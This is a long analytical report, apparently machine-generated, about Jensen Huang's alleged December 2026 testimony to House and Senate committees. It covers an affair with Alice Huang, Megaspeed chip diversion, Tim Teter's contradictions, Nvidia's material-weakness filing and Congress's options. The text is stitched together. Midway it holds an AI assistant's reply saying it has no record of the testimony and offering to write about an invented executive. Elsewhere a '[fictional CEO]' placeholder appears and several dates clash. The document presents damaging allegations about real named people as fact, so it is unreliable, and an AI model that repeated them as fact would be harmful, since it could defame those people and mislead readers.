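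Many companies avoid naming an heir early because doing so can drive out the other candidates. But Nvidia's board needed a successor less than three weeks before the interview, and it named only an interim one before bringing Huang back. Trump said on December 4 that without Huang, "I don't believe you have much of a company." If the president believes that, he has a reason to protect Huang from the consequences of any investigation, and a foreign intelligence service has a reason to focus on Huang.

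## How often he said he did not know, and how his answers hold up

Huang told the committees that few people knew the technology industry as well as he did, but he often said he could not answer their questions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know." That is 260 in 253 pages and 11 hours of testimony, or about one a page and one every two and a half minutes.

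Judging by the committee's references, a page of the transcript seems to have 25 lines. If a typical question and answer takes five lines, which is a guess, Huang used one of the two phrases in about a fifth of his answers.

A close precedent is the closed interview that James Comey, the former FBI director, gave to two House committees in December 2018. Trump complained afterwards that Comey had said he didn't know or couldn't remember 245 times. The transcript was 235 pages long, so the rate was almost identical to Huang's. But Trump's figure covered more phrasings than the committee's count of Huang's answers, and Huang's rate would be somewhat higher if counted the same way.

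The count of 260 is an imprecise measure of what Huang failed to answer. It omits replies such as "Not that I recall, sir" and "I'm not certain, sir," which don't contain the exact phrases counted. It is also inflated because the questioners kept returning to the same subjects. A witness who has truly forgotten one meeting adds five to the total if asked about it five times. The total also includes questions about things few chief executives would know, such as how many chips went to one customer. Some uses of "I don't know" may also be real answers. If Huang said "I don't know him" about Kang Wei, he was firmly denying that he knew him.

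### The kinds of non-answer

The phrase count also leaves out answers that Huang qualified or passed to someone else. Ma (2026), in *'Do you have a memory disorder?'*, notes that Huang often added "to my knowledge" or said he "believed so" where a plain yes or no would have done. Some of his non-answers would be easier to prove false than others.

| Kind | Example | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
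| No memory | He did not recall telling the US government about Alice Huang | A recent message or form in which he discussed whether to report her |
| No knowledge | He did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed | An email in which someone told him |
| Hedge | Megaspeed had not diverted chips, "to the best of my knowledge" | Evidence that he had heard otherwise |
| Referral to the general counsel | He named Tim Teter as the executive responsible for export compliance | Records of Huang making compliance decisions himself |
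| Referral to the government | He would sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale was legal | Nothing, because it is a position on policy |

When a questioner asked Huang whether he had reviewed materials related to Megaspeed, he hedged, saying he didn't believe so. The questioner replied, "Mr. Huang, do you have a memory disorder?" Huang's lawyer objected that this was "not appropriate." The remark was rude, but the frustration is understandable. If the question was about his preparation for the interview, he needed to remember only the previous few weeks. But lawyers often try to keep a witness from describing what he read with them, which would be a reason to answer vaguely.

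A second exchange shows that at least one hedge did not reflect real doubt. A committee member asked whether the witness had had affairs since 2023 with any foreign nationals other than one already named. "I don't believe so," the witness said. The member asked how he could be unable to confirm such a thing, and he changed his answer to "I have not." He had learned nothing new in between, so he seems to have added "I don't believe" out of habit or on advice. The questioners might have got firmer answers on other subjects by objecting in the same way.

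The committee's index describes this exchange inaccurately. It has [witness] denying "any other extramarital affairs" since 2023 and omits the words about foreign nationals. [Newspaper] has reported that he also had an affair with a [company] executive, so the index makes him appear to have lied under oath. [Source]'s account of the question leaves no obvious conflict.

Mast also asked Huang whether, as chief executive, "the buck stops with you?" Huang said, "I guess so. Yes sir," according to the Associated Press. But Mast told reporters that Huang had pointed to Teter as the person ultimately responsible for export compliance (Stanciuc, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026; ABC News, *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls*, 2026). The two answers are compatible, since a chief executive can be responsible for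 everything and still leave compliance to his lawyers. But they did not help the committees much. When Teter testified the next day, he "passed the buck to subordinates in many cases," Moolenaar said in a statement (IANS, *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview*, 2026).

### Why he may have answered this way

The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) called Huang "largely evasive." Evasion is one explanation for his answers, but three others are more innocent.

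Huang may simply have a bad memory. In September, five weeks before the Times reported the espionage allegation, he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that he couldn't remember his own address or phone number, and that he had once panicked at a gas pump because it asked for his ZIP code. He clearly didn't invent this for Congress. But many people forget numbers that someone else keeps for them, and forgetting whether you reported an affair to the government is different. Huang also remembered some subjects quite well. He recalled that he had met Alice Huang at an event in Southeast Asia, that he "made the first move," and that Trump had first wanted 50% of the H200 revenue.

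His distance from the details explains more of his answers. With about 60 direct reports, Huang can't follow every customer, and he could easily not have known what checks his staff had made on Megaspeed. This isn't a complete excuse, because he has long defended this structure as a way to get information quickly, without layers of managers. But distance can't explain why he didn't know things about his own conduct, such as whether he had deleted messages with the president.

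His lawyers also had good reason to make him cautious. Besides the SEC's inquiry, the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Prosecutors wanted its information and were not treating it as a suspect at the time, but it could become one. If Huang had estimated how many chips went to Megaspeed and got it wrong, he would have had a false statement to explain.

Caution best fits the pattern of his answers. He was fairly open about the ballroom donation and the affair, where the main facts were already public, and much less open about Megaspeed, compliance and his clearance. But a witness who was deliberately hiding things would probably answer the same way. A lawyer is allowed to tell a client not to speculate, but not to claim he has forgotten something he remembers. The transcript alone can't show whether Huang was avoiding speculation or pretending to forget. Other people's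 testimony and records are a better test, and some became available over the next three days.

### Teter and the favor

Teter testified on December 2 to the leaders of the same two committees. Afterwards, lawmakers said he had "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Dent, 2026, *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*). Moolenaar said there were "multiple discrepancies" on security policies, chip diversion and the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. He named subjects rather than specific statements, so outsiders would need Teter's transcript to check the claim.

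Most of what the public knows about his testimony comes from the Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The most serious part concerns his approach to the Commerce Department about Megaspeed.

Teter said he learned by email of a 2025 meeting at which Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Raymond Teh and Jay Puri, discussed Singapore's investigation into Alice Huang with her and a Megaspeed lawyer. Puri ran Nvidia's worldwide sales at the time. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on." He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days. He then told Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, about a "strange issue." Kessler referred him to the enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly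 unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

The questioners asked whether Huang had wanted this done as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility."

Teter's answer falls well short of an accusation. He was talking about Huang's motives, and once he knew about the affair he could hardly rule out a favor. Huang may also have had an ordinary business reason, since any supplier would want to know whether such a large customer was in trouble. The guest list gives this explanation some support, because a man arranging a private favor would not usually bring two colleagues and the customer's lawyer, but Huang could have had both motives.

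Teter has his own interests to protect. His approach had worried some of the Commerce investigators, and he looks better if a boss who was hiding something sent him than if he made the approach on his own. He also told the committees that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. That information presumably included the affair. He expressed surprise at learning of it, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026).

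Huang's account is less detailed than Teter's, but they broadly agree. Huang also said he had spoken to Teter after Alice Huang contacted him. Teter added the meeting and who attended it. The accounts contradict each other only if someone asked Huang about such a meeting and he denied it. But Huang said he did not recall the details of his talks with Teter about Megaspeed, which makes it hard for him to dispute Teter's version.

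Even on the most innocent reading, [fictional CEO] had a conflict of interest that his general counsel did not know about. A lawyer who knew he was sleeping with the subject of the investigation would probably have refused to make the call, or at least told Commerce why he was asking.

### When and why Nvidia cut off Megaspeed

Teter testified that he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. The Justice and Commerce departments say Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. Either Nvidia acted in two steps, perhaps stopping new orders in June and everything else in October, or one of the dates is wrong.

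If Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June, Teter was asking about a former customer when he approached Commerce in August 2025. If it waited until October, he was asking about a company Nvidia could still have been supplying, and Nvidia had more money at stake in the answer. Nvidia's order records should settle the date quickly.

In the House, Huang said he didn't know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later he explained to the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes, according to a *Fortune* report linked in Gerut (2026), *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec*.

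Taken literally, these answers conflict. Somebody may have told Huang the reason on Wednesday, since the committees were questioning Teter about Megaspeed that day. Or his House answer may have covered only what he knew in 2025. In either case, he could have learned the reason before Tuesday by asking his own staff.

The boxes also undermine his main defense of Megaspeed, that Nvidia had visited its sites and found no evidence of smuggling. Inspectors couldn't know whether there were servers in boxes they couldn't open. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Huang had once claimed to have "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, and that the chips were now reportedly turning up in a data center project in Shanghai. If Huang did say that, it is hard to see how he could have counted chips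 in boxes that nobody at Nvidia could open.

Teter's standard for suspicion was not strict. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. For a customer with more than 100,000 chips, 50 could easily be a clerical error, but Chinese military bodies have also bought chips in small batches.

He said Nvidia had blocked sales to companies in Alice Huang's wider network since November 2026, but that it may not have told the server makers. If they don't know about the block, it might stop very few sales.

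### When the relationship ended

The clearest contradiction in Huang's own testimony is about dates. Ma reports that he told the House he believed he had last had sex with Alice Huang in 2025, then told the Senate it was early 2026. The Associated Press also has him telling senators that the relationship lasted into early 2026.

The two answers can't both be right, but the error could be small. December 2025 and January 2026 are only weeks apart, and he had qualified the first answer with "believed." The second date was also worse for him, which makes a lie in the House less likely, unless he knew that someone could prove the later date.

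Events in between made it worse for him. By early 2026, Trump had approved the H200 sales, and Huang was about to join the president's science council. Nvidia had also blocked Megaspeed by then, whichever version of the dates is right. Gerut reports that Huang told senators he had continued the relationship after the block, and after learning that the Singapore authorities had detained Alice Huang. He therefore had at least two warnings that being close to her was risky for Nvidia's chief executive, whatever he thought about espionage.

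I don't have a record of Jensen Huang's testimony to two House committees in December 2026, so I can't say how often he said he did not know or how his answers hold up. If you share the transcripts and any evidence you want his answers checked against, I can write the paragraph from those. If the report is fiction, I can write it about an invented executive.

They also met in Beijing in May 2026, after Trump left at the end of the state visit. Huang testified that Nvidia sales staff brought her to his hotel, where they had "a short celebration" of "a new phase of her life." She offered ideas about how Nvidia could present itself better to job seekers. Ma places this meeting after Teter's advice, but he dates the meeting to May and the advice to mid-2026, which suggests the opposite order. The committees can ask Teter when he gave the advice, because if it came before the meeting, Huang ignored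 his own lawyer.

According to the Republican summary, Teter said that while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, Alice Huang approached a group of Nvidia employees and asked for a government affairs job in China. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* (2026) reported that, according to a House Democrat, Teter said she asked Jensen Huang himself. Alice Huang did not get the job, but only Teter's transcript can show whether the members are describing two requests or one conversation.

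The request makes Huang's account of the hotel meeting look incomplete, because advice about Nvidia's image among job seekers sounds much like the start of a job application. It does not contradict his testimony that she never lobbied him on export controls. A government affairs post would have given her a routine reason to talk to both Nvidia's leaders and Chinese officials, which an intelligence service would value, but someone leaving a troubled company might want such a job for the salary.

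### How his wording changed in the Senate

The Senate hearing lasted slightly over three hours, and each senator had six minutes. That is a poor format for getting detailed answers, but Huang was in some ways clearer there than in his 11 hours with the House.

Huang had told the House only that he had seen the reports of smuggling and did not deny it had happened. When Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, asked whether it was happening, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (also reported in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This goes further than his House answer without contradicting it. It also makes his refusal on Tuesday look more like caution than ignorance, since little about chip smuggling had changed by Thursday.

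His written statement to the Senate, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, differs from his House testimony in three places.

He told the House that he did not recall being aware of the Ministry of State Security's interest in Nvidia's technology. In his Senate statement, he wrote that he "of course" knew China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. The two statements are technically compatible, because the first concerns an intelligence agency rather than the country as a whole. He probably took the House question very literally, and his answer made him sound much less informed than he was.

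He became firmer about Alice Huang. His House statement said he did not *believe* he had given her confidential information. He later wrote to the Senate that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." The Senate version drops the hedge and adds "sensitive," which covers more than company secrets, so it would be much easier to disprove. If the US surveillance of Alice Huang caught him discussing an upcoming license decision, for example, the Senate statement would probably be false, though the House statement might still be true.

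Huang's answer on Megaspeed weakened over the week. On Tuesday he said that, as far as he knew, the company did not divert chips. On Thursday he switched to the past tense, saying "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips," and mentioned recent media reports that raised additional questions. Scott noticed the tense and said he hoped it meant Huang now had doubts. Huang had weakly vouched for Megaspeed on Tuesday, but his Thursday statement describes only what he used to think and could be true even if the company had diverted chips.

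Some of his Senate testimony only added detail to what he had told the House. He had said that he talked to Trump before the interview, and he told senators that Trump called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia.

Several senators thought he was lying. Warren accused him of lying about smuggling, military use, Megaspeed's chips and the affair. Her charges were mostly about public statements he had made over the previous two years, so they don't show that he lied to the House. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told CNN there were "inconsistencies" in Huang's Senate testimony and a "good chance" that he had lied (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*). The change of dates is an inconsistency, but whether it was a lie depends on what Huang remembered on Tuesday.

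### Who set the conditions on the H200

Huang told the House that it is up to the government to decide whether a sale is legal, but Teter's testimony makes that answer less convincing. Huang put it most clearly in his Senate statement, where he wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully."

Teter said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him the proposed national security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies. The Republican summary calls the Chinese firms "Chinese military companies," a label Alibaba has rejected.

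Regulators often ask an industry whether a proposed rule is workable, and Kessler may have wanted to know which conditions the buyers would accept. Exporters much less often speak for their foreign customers while officials are deciding how to protect the country from misuse of the exports. Nvidia did not necessarily act improperly, since a government official asked it to do this. But it was helping to shape the conditions, so its chief executive can't fairly describe its role as only obeying them. It is also unclear how much Huang knew about Teter's work.

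The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to facilitate the H200 sales. When the questioners raised reports that the two firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion *within* China mattered. It matters because approving customers achieves very little if they can pass H200s to the military.

### Nvidia's filing of December 4

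Late on Friday, shortly before the committees published Huang's transcript, Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, notes that Nvidia usually files it on the day it announces its results, which was November 17 this quarter. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had said on Tuesday that she still expected to meet the deadline.

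Nvidia gave "material weaknesses" in its internal controls as the reason. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused a misstatement in its past accounts, but it told investors to stop relying on management's earlier conclusion about its controls and on the related opinion of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

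The causes it gave had more to do with managers' conduct than with bookkeeping. Senior managers "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and did not report their relationships as company policy required. This agrees with what Huang told the Senate the day before, that he had not disclosed the affair to his board (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions at contentious Senate hearing*, 2026). It fits poorly with the board's statement 11 days earlier that it was satisfied with his candor and ability to lead.

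The board's investigation has also grown. It now covers Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees and possible breaches of export rules, as well as whether his relationship with Alice Huang broke the law or company policy. The board is also investigating Jay Puri, an executive at the 2025 meeting about Alice Huang, and his unreported relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Supermicro. Employees had made reports involving Puri to Nvidia's internal hotline, but nobody passed those reports to the right people. Supermicro told *Fortune* that the sales leader did not manage its purchases from Nvidia or decide which customers got the chips.

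Huang told the House that he *believed* Nvidia had followed export law. That answer now carries less weight, because his own company won't say the same thing without checking. But an unfinished investigation does not make his answer false, and the independent directors may have kept some of their work from him, since they are also investigating him.

Nvidia is also reviewing "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules. Huang had told senators that any leak probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer." Taiwan is near the start of the supply chain, so a problem there could be much closer to Nvidia than Huang suggested.

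Nvidia is re-evaluating its disclosures in light of the week's testimony by Huang and Teter, according to *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (Bomey, 2026). Its lawyers therefore have to compare what the two men said under oath with what Nvidia has told investors before the five-day extension for the quarterly report runs out.

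## How the committee leaders reacted and how the inquiry can continue

The four committee leaders' accounts of what mattered in the testimony barely overlap. The Republican chairmen talked about Huang, who they said poorly understood the threat from China, while the senior Democrats talked mostly about the White House.

### The chairmen's conclusions

Mast told reporters that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall," Curi reported. That is probably an exaggeration, since the count by Mast's own committee averages about one such phrase a page, and a page can hold several answers. But Mast's argument didn't depend on the number. He reasoned that a chief executive can get any information in his company, so if Huang truthfully didn't know these things, he had shown "willful blindness."

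Mast's argument allows for only two possibilities, that Huang lied or that he was deliberately ignorant. But Huang may never have thought to ask about one customer among many, since nobody can look into everything he is entitled to see. Mast's argument is stronger where Huang had a particular reason to ask. According to The Straits Times, Mast said Huang had been unaware that his clearance required him to disclose relationships with foreign nationals. That duty was Huang's own, so the size of his company doesn't excuse him for not knowing about it.

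Moolenaar told reporters that Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit." In his written statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: “Jensen Huang Has Been Very Naive About the Challenge We Face From China”* (2026), he called Huang "very naive" but also said he'd had a hard time believing Huang's claims of ignorance. These accusations don't fit together well. If Huang really didn't know about Chinese espionage, the answer is better training and tighter rules, but if he was pretending, he misled Congress under oath. Moolenaar seems to have settled on naivety, at least for now, since he asked for legislation and did not mention prosecution.

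One of Moolenaar's examples became weaker between Tuesday and Friday. On the night of the interview, he said Huang had never *heard* about Chinese espionage and influence efforts in Taiwan when meeting business leaders on his dozens of visits there. When the Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript, it said Huang claimed never to have *spoken* about those efforts while in Taiwan. The second claim is much easier to believe, because a visiting chip executive may well discuss only business but would have trouble avoiding news coverage of the subject.

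Moolenaar did welcome one change, saying Huang had dropped his argument that chip smuggling was "fake news" and had begun to soften his opposition to legislation against it.

By December 4, the chairmen had adopted "willful blindness" as their joint conclusion. They also praised Huang's "brilliance" and promised to "continue to hold him accountable," without saying how. Neither chairman's statement asked Nvidia to replace him, although in November Moolenaar had welcomed the prospect of new leaders.

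### The Democrats' conclusions

Meeks published his account the same night in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. This contradicts the Reuters report from that evening, in which Meeks said Huang had *not* identified the chips as Nvidia's. The written statement probably reflects Meeks's view better, since his office had time to check it, but it may still overstate what Huang said. The Republican majority had strong reason to publicize such an admission, yet it wrote only that Huang had admitted there was evidence of AI chip smuggling, without saying the chips were Nvidia's.

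Most of Meeks's statement was about the administration. He called the White House's advice to be "thoughtful" a "thinly veiled attempt" to limit Huang's testimony. He asked why officials had not told Nvidia about their security concerns, had not vetted the H200 license applications carefully and had not adopted new rules against smuggling. (The administration did restrict remote access to chips on November 16, so on the last point his complaint is partly that it acted late.)

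Meeks's most important question was about the investigation that Trump said had cleared Huang before Trump helped him get his job back. According to Meeks, Huang confirmed that nobody from the administration had ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. This must refer to contact as part of that investigation, because the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025. Officials could have reviewed the intelligence on Alice Huang without speaking to Jensen Huang. But if they questioned neither him nor his employees, they could say at most that they had found nothing against him in the files they already held, which is a weak basis for telling Nvidia's directors that he posed no risk.

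Khanna told CNN that the "biggest thing" he had learned was that Vice President Vance had called Nvidia's board, and that Vance "has a lot to answer for." *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) reported that neither the White House nor Vance's office responded to a request for comment, and that Trump had told CNBC after the reinstatement that he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly." Exactly what Vance said is still unclear, but Trump's remark makes it hard for the administration to deny that it lobbied the directors.

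Each side left out most of what the other found important. The Republican index to the transcript has 13 entries, none of them about the ballroom, Vance or the White House's guidance. Meeks did not mention Alice Huang, the devices or the security clearance. However, the Select Committee did highlight Huang's testimony that nobody had given him a defensive briefing, which reflects worse on the government than on him.

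Both parties still had unanswered questions after the testimony. Reuters reported that committee leaders were concerned that Huang had not been candid enough, but Meeks, in his written statement, welcomed Huang's promises to cooperate and blamed the White House for trying to restrict Huang, without calling him evasive. The chairmen blamed Huang himself for the gaps in his testimony.

Partisanship could explain the committee leaders' reactions, but it doesn't explain how Senate Republicans have behaved. Mast and Moolenaar belong to Trump's party, and Democrats see a campaign issue, as the full headline of PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026) shows. But on December 3, the Republican-led Senate Banking Committee voted to authorize a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*,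 called the scandal one of the few issues on which Republicans in Congress have broadly defied the president.

### Replies from Nvidia and the administration

After Thursday's Senate hearing, Nvidia said Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws" and described new measures to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman and Feldman. But the next day it told investors that its internal controls had material weaknesses, and its directors are still investigating possible breaches of the export rules.

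Huang's lawyers seem to have defended him mainly inside the interview room, where they objected to questions they considered improper.

Trump told reporters on December 4 that Huang had "made a mistake" and had apologized for it. He hoped everything would come out, people would learn from it and Huang could "get back to business," according to the Associated Press. He defended Huang again on Fox News that day but granted that Huang may have deserved the senators' tough questions (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). Trump was not asking Congress to stop its inquiry.

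A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The attorney general's earlier assurance had covered only Huang. The new statement is surprising because the department is investigating one of Nvidia's largest former customers and has subpoenaed Nvidia for information. Prosecutors may have nothing against the company so far, but they normally wait until a case is closed before telling the press.

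### What Congress can do next

Congress has several ways to continue, and the ones with more legal force need more votes or more cooperation from the Justice Department.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | What can stop it | Status on December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document request | A chair, by letter | Weeks | The recipient can refuse or stall | Scott has announced a demand that Nvidia preserve records |
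| More witnesses | A chair, by invitation | Two weeks or more | The witness can decline | Huang has agreed to return; Lutnick is due in the Senate on December 17 |
| Examination of Huang's devices | Nvidia and Huang, unless a committee subpoenas the contents | Days to copy, weeks or months to analyze | A dispute over privilege or trade secrets | Senators have asked for it |
| Subpoena | The chair alone in most House committees | Days to issue, weeks to get an answer | The Fifth Amendment, executive privilege or the end of this Congress | Authorized for Lutnick; under discussion for Nvidia's board |
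| Contempt | The committee, then the full House or Senate | Weeks to vote, months or years to enforce | A lost vote or a refusal to prosecute | Only possible |
| Criminal referral | Any member, by letter | Days to send, months or years to produce a case | The Justice Department or a pardon | Only possible |

### Documents and witnesses

A letter asking for documents has no legal force, but it puts the recipient at some risk. At the Senate hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, "no matter how tangential," according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Anyone at Nvidia who deletes a message after receiving that demand will find it much harder to argue that the deletion was innocent.

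Meeks wrote that Huang made a similar commitment to the House, to preserve his messages with the president and senior officials "going forward." That does not cover the messages he has already deleted. Mollman reported that Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and could not recall whether he had deleted messages with either. The committees will have to look for the missing messages on Trump's and Lutnick's phones.

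The minority party can also write letters. Senior House Democrats wrote to Trump in November to demand answers about Nvidia, but a president can ignore such letters.

The committees can call more witnesses quickly if those people are willing. According to Meeks, Huang agreed to return and to make other Nvidia employees available. Jay Puri and Raymond Teh would be good choices because Teter said they attended the 2025 meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. The committees could ask them who called the meeting and whether Jensen Huang wanted Teter to help her. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whom the chairmen asked to appear on November 12, could describe his talks with Teter.

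The committees would most like to question Alice Huang, but they probably can't, because Congress has no practical way to compel testimony from a foreign citizen who stays outside the United States.

### The devices

Huang gave his devices to Nvidia, so senators could have them examined soon if he and the company agreed. Specialists can copy a phone in a day, but agreeing on what they may look at takes longer because the devices probably hold trade secrets, family messages and conversations with lawyers. A common solution is for an outside team to copy everything, remove the privileged material and search the rest for spyware and for messages on agreed subjects.

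If Nvidia refused, a committee could issue a subpoena, but the rules of both chambers mention papers, correspondence and documents. These terms clearly cover the messages on a phone, but less clearly the phone itself, which examiners would need in order to check for spyware. Congress can't get a search warrant, but federal prosecutors can if they persuade a judge that the devices probably contain evidence of a crime.

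### Subpoenas

In November, the House chairmen used the threat of a subpoena to press Huang and Teter for interviews, giving them until a Friday evening to agree, according to IANS's *US: House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026). The committees announced the following Tuesday that both men had agreed.

Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena without a vote. Mast's predecessor used that power to subpoena Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and the Select Committee on China has subpoenaed Chinese telecom companies. Recipients generally can't sue to block a congressional subpoena, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. Their usual choices are to comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt.

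If the committees subpoenaed Huang for a second session, he could decline to answer questions that might incriminate him. A committee could then compel him to answer by voting, with a two-thirds majority, to seek a court order granting him immunity, which stops prosecutors from using his answers against him. That could jeopardize a later prosecution. Oliver North, a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, had his convictions overturned because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Nvidia itself has no right against self-incrimination, so seeking the company's records would be less risky than compelling Huang to testify.

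The Senate has gone further than the House. Lutnick had put off an earlier date to testify, and he committed to December 17 only after negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, still wanted a guarantee, so he moved to authorize a subpoena. The committee approved the motion by voice vote, with no audible opposition. Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote if Lutnick doesn't appear.

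Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for this at the hearing after saying he didn't believe anything Huang had told him. The directors could settle several questions that Huang can't, including what Vance told them and why they chose the largest ballroom donation. They are private citizens with reputations to protect, so most would probably appear if asked.

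### Contempt

If someone defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and the full chamber then votes on the recommendation. Both votes need a simple majority. If the chamber approves, the presiding officer sends the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, who can ask a grand jury for an indictment. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor with a sentence of one month to a year in jail.

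Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's case shows how fast contempt proceedings can move when everyone involved wants them to. A House committee subpoenaed him on September 23, 2021, the House voted on October 21, and a grand jury indicted him on November 12. At that pace, a subpoena issued on Monday, December 7, would lead to a House vote on January 4, a day after this Congress ends.

Other contempt cases have stalled. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted to hold Blinken in contempt in September 2024, but the full House never took it up. In 2019, the House held Trump's first commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, in contempt over documents about the census, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. The department almost never prosecutes officials who withhold information on the president's orders. If Lutnick defied a subpoena with Trump's support, he would probably face little more than the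 embarrassment Ross did.

Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. The House spent two years trying to question Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn before it got an interview through a settlement. The Senate has a statute for such lawsuits and can use it to move faster against private parties. In March 2016 it voted to sue the chief executive of the classified-ads website Backpage, and a judge ordered him to hand over documents that August. The statute would work against Nvidia's directors, but it largely exempts federal officials acting in their official capacity, so it would be little help with Lutnick.

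Huang has testified voluntarily and promised to return, so he has given the committees no grounds to hold him in contempt. If he lied about what he remembered, prosecutors could charge him with making a false statement, which is a separate offense.

### A referral to the Justice Department

A criminal referral is a letter in which Congress tells prosecutors it thinks someone broke the law. A committee may vote on the referral to give it more weight, but no rule requires a vote. The Justice Department does not have to act on the letter. Prosecutors can already read Huang's transcript and compare it with other evidence without a referral.

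None of the four leaders mentioned a referral in their statements on Huang's interview, and the evidence for one is still thin. The clearest inconsistency so far is that he has given different dates for the end of the affair, but he had qualified his answer to the House. A serious referral would need a document showing that he knew something he denied knowing. The committees would do better to get Nvidia's records first.

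They would also be sending the letter to a department that has just told reporters it has nothing against him. If it declines to act, the case of Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, suggests they might be able to try again. In October 2024, House Republicans referred Cuomo to President Biden's Justice Department, accusing him of lying in a transcribed interview about a report on nursing home deaths during the pandemic. They sent the referral again after Trump took office, and within weeks news organizations reported that the department had opened an investigation. Prosecutors have until December 2031 to charge Huang over the House interview, so a committee could resend its referral after the next presidential election.

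### The new Congress in January

This Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. House subpoenas expire then, because each new House is legally a separate body that adopts its own rules and creates its own committees. A new chair can reissue a subpoena, but the recipient gets a new deadline and another chance to negotiate. Witnesses who expect friendlier treatment in January can stall for the remaining four weeks, which include Christmas.

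The transcript remains a House record that committees in the next Congress can use, and a false statement in it would still be a crime.

PBS News described Democrats in late November as euphoric over their "sweeping midterm victories." They needed a net gain of only three seats from the 2024 result to win the House, so they will almost certainly control it. Meeks, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2023, would then be the natural choice to chair it again, subject to a vote of his party's members. Mast could at most stay on as its senior Republican. He would lose the power to issue subpoenas and most of the committee's staff, so the chairmen have very little time to keep their promise to hold Huang accountable.

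Under Meeks, the committee would probably spend less time on Huang's understanding of Chinese espionage and more on the ballroom, Vance's call and the H200 licenses. That would slow the inquiry, because the White House can claim executive privilege and fight in court for years, while Nvidia usually has commercial reasons to cooperate with Congress. Meeks might learn more by asking Nvidia about its conversations with the White House.

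The Select Committee on China has a less certain future because it is not permanent and will disappear on January 3 unless the new House votes to recreate it. The House first established it in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, with most Democrats in favor, and renewed it in its rules for the current Congress. Democrats could renew it the same way in January, and the Huang affair gives them a good reason to. Khanna would be an obvious candidate for chair, but the Speaker appoints the chair and could choose someone else. If Democrats let the committee lapse, Foreign Affairs could continue the inquiry alone, since it took part in both interviews and has authority over export controls.

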